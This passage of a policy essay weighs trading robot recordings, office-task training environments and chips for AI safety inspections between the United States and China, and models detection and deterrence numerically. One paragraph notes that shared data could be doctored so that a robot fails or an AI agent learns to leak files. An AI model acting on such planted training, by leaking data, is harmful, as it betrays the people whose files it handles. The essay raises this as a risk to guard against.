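Under the reversed agreement, the leader, the United States, would receive the data. China's state-backed training centres would let named American robot companies train on new recordings every month, inside a data centre in China. In return, American labs would declare their large training runs and admit inspectors. China would see the declarations and chip records, and could stop supplying recordings if the labs broke the terms. The United States would see which recordings its companies used, and could send the inspectors home if China broke them. If China adopts the data export limits it has been considering, it could waive them as a reward. China doesn't seem to have offered robot data to anyone.

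The recordings are probably worth too little to secure inspections of American labs. By the earlier estimate, an American company could match a year of a Chinese centre's recordings within weeks by spending about $50 million on robots, plus wages. If losing access would cost American companies $100 million in total, even a 50% chance of detection would deter only cheating worth less than $50 million, and a secret frontier model would be worth far more. Recordings of how people pick things up also go out of date slowly, though a company that changes its robots' hands may need new recordings.

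The benefits and burdens would also often fall on different companies. A robot maker would get the recordings, while an AI lab with no use for them would have to admit Chinese inspectors. In the first agreement, the labs that buy the environments also accept inspection, so each has its own reason to comply.

Either side could sabotage the data it shares. A few doctored recordings might teach a robot to fail in a particular situation, and a doctored office environment might teach a Chinese AI agent to leak files. Each recipient would have to test the data before relying on it, and might not find all the sabotage.

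An exchange of office environments for robot data, with inspections on both sides, would be easier to present as fair, and each government would hold something the other wanted. But if one suspended access, the other would probably retaliate. The United States would also still be giving the more valuable data.

### Paying with a more capable model

Giving a rival lab training data in exchange for a safety agreement may advance the capabilities the agreement is meant to limit. According to Roko's Basilisk, Tencent's shopping list for a machine learning conference in Seoul in August 2026 included data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Self-improvement data presumably means tasks in which a model helps build better models. An agreement that supplied such data would be hard to defend as a safety measure.

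Leaving such subjects off the list reduces the danger, but skills carry over between subjects. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that models trained on many kinds of checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning and that nobody taught them. An agent that learns to plan a month of bookkeeping and correct its own mistakes may also become better at planning a cyberattack. Labs' spending suggests that environments matter a great deal to general progress. As of September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

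Supporters could reply that Chinese labs already buy these environments and promise nothing in return, so the agreement would add inspections and remove the most dangerous subjects. This is a good answer if sales would otherwise continue, but it won't persuade someone who expects a lasting ban, because in that case the agreement would give Chinese labs data they couldn't otherwise get.

The trade's net effect on safety also depends on how likely China is to keep its promise, since the labs get the data either way. Suppose the promise would prevent 30 units of expected harm if China kept it, and giving the labs the data would add 10. The trade would then reduce expected harm overall if the chance of compliance were above about 33%. If the data added 25 units, the chance would have to be above about 83%.

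The inspections could miss improvements that come from the data, because training on a small set of tasks falls far below the 10²⁶ threshold. Daley notes that reasoning models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more compute to answer a question. The agreement should therefore also require labs to report how much they train on the licensed environments, and the host could check those reports against its own records.

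The United States could instead offer data that mainly makes models safer, such as examples of dangerous requests that a model should refuse. Singer wants the two countries to compare ways of testing models for extreme risks, but to withhold both their methods for extracting sensitive information and any specialist knowledge that could increase risks in fields such as biology. Such exchanges would be much less dangerous than selling environments, but they would also give Washington less leverage, because a lab that lost access to safety tests could still compete.

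### Substitutes, vendors and thieves

A threat to cut off data encourages the target to make its own, and China has already responded this way to restrictions on chips. The US trade representative said the May 2026 summit did not cover chip export controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that Beijing no longer treats loosening them as a top priority. Beijing has restricted imports of American chips, and the American controls help its push for self-reliance by sending Chinese companies to Chinese suppliers. If China will accept worse chips to avoid depending on the United States, it will probably accept worse training tasks too, since it can improve its tasks much faster than its chips.

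A reliable supply of American data might slow the growth of China's own data industry, because Chinese labs would have less reason to pay for worse domestic data. The labs and Beijing may disagree about whether to rely on American data. Labs want the best environments they can get this year, but Beijing may care more about having a domestic industry in five years, and it can subsidise one.

American vendors would probably comply with licensing rules. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) cites a New York Post report that four large data companies work for Chinese labs as well as leading American labs and the Pentagon. Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, warned them to stop working for China if they want US government contracts. At least one of the four earns so little in China that it would lose more by offending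 Washington than by giving up its Chinese business.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* gives a more general reason to act early. It argues that a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American firms in China because their commercial ties were too entrenched. Frontier AI still involves only about two dozen labs in the two countries, so governments may be able to set rules before similar ties form. This seems plausible for the labs and the largest vendors. Acting early doesn't help with small companies in places like Poland or Kenya that hire their own experts, and the United States would need other governments to license those companies' sales as well.

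A lab that loses access to data might still steal it. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes a data breach at Mercor as a threat to the American advantage in specialised data. If a lab had a 30% chance of getting the new environments despite a cut-off, the loss of 212.5 would fall to about 149, and the required chance of detection would rise from 47% to 67%.

### Spending access on trade

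A government that controls access to something valuable may use that control for purposes unrelated to AI safety. In 2025, the United States twice gave up some of its control over AI chips in return for money. Nvidia and AMD first agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licences, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue*. In December, the government agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, again for a share of the revenue. FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the December deal, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the chip Nvidia could sell before (FDD, 2025).

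Data would be at least as tempting to trade away, because few voters have heard of training environments and no factory town depends on them. A president could allow data sales to China in return for coal purchases or rare earths, and China would get the data without promising anything about AI.

Congress could reduce this risk by writing the condition into law, so that a lab qualified for licences only while inspectors certified its compliance. The law on Chinese companies' audits worked in a similar way. A licensing law would also make the reward more believable to China, since a president angry about tariffs couldn't withhold licences from a lab that had complied. However, the White House's AI Action Plan calls high-quality training data "a national strategic asset", as Dagher notes, and a Congress that shared that view would probably rather ban the sales than promise to allow them.

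### Chips, data or both

Proposals to trade chips for safeguards are much more developed than anything similar for data. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that refuse international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set rules for frontier training and monitor whether countries followed them. Only countries that complied could import large quantities of the most advanced chips, though the others could regain access by complying.

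Belfield would build this in stages. Chipmakers and large buyers would first register every advanced chip under a unique number. Auditors would then check at random that chips were at their registered locations. Later chips would have built-in security features, and countries would tie exports to the agency's rules only after that. One feature would slow or stop a chip unless the issuer kept renewing its digital certificate, so a supplier could restrict chips it had already sold.

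Anyone with this much power would find it hard to promise credibly not to abuse it. Aarne and Petrie warn that whoever approves such renewals could refuse to sign to extract excessive concessions from everyone else. They suggest letting a single approver extend the existing rules, but a state could then keep using the old rules after the others had agreed to tighten them. China seems unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that the US could disable during a dispute over Taiwan.

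Even ordinary chips are better suited to conditional access than data is. Belfield points out that they are hard to stockpile, because new generations make them uncompetitive within a few years or even months. Only a handful of producing countries would need to join the agreement, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield concedes that it would encourage smuggling and home-grown supply, and that countries without access might resent it. He also considers an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China. In that form, the agreement would put more pressure on chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates than on China, America's main rival.

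Part of the legal framework already exists. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes export rules with safety conditions, based partly on the American Validated End User programme of 2007. That programme lets approved companies, initially in China, receive certain sensitive goods without a separate licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring and limits on how they use the goods. The United States could keep a similar list of approved data buyers.

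Singer rejects any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously, so Singer thinks both governments can discuss these risks out of self-interest. Self-interest alone may be enough to produce shared testing methods, but it seems less likely to get inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

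Chips might also become less valuable as leverage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a lab whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget never changes. Better chips and algorithms help both labs, but each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. Under the paper's main assumptions, the gap between the two labs' models in how well they predict text grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. Under an older estimate of how models improve with compute, the gap grows for about ten years before shrinking.

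This result applies to models that learn from a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models things that no existing text contains. Most of the value of new training environments comes from teaching such things, so access to data could become more important as leverage while access to chips became less important. But labs need chips to run the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires and to serve their customers, so chips seem unlikely to lose their value soon.

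| | Data alone | Chips alone | Chips and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder can stop | New environments | New sales, or rented chips within minutes | Both |
| What the recipient keeps | Trained models and recorded tasks | Trained models and purchased chips | All of these |
| How fast China could replace it | Probably a year or two for office work | Probably many years for the most advanced chips | Slowly, because shortages of each make the other harder to replace |
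| Main political obstacle | Washington has to restrict sales before it can license them | Washington has kept chip controls out of the AI talks | Congress would have to accept both kinds of sale |

A combined agreement could also make cheating easier to detect. If Chinese labs rented chips in the same neutral data centre that hosted the environments, the operator could see how much training they did there and stop it at once. Inspectors would still have to check the labs' own data centres in China, and the labs would probably refuse to bring their best models to a building they didn't control.

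Data alone might be enough for a smaller promise. If China would gain only 20 by secretly breaking a promise to declare its large runs, fast-ageing data would deter it with a 10% chance of detection, and even slow-ageing data would deter it with a 69% chance. A promise that requires China to give up so little would also restrain it less, but Washington could offer data for it without changing the chip controls.
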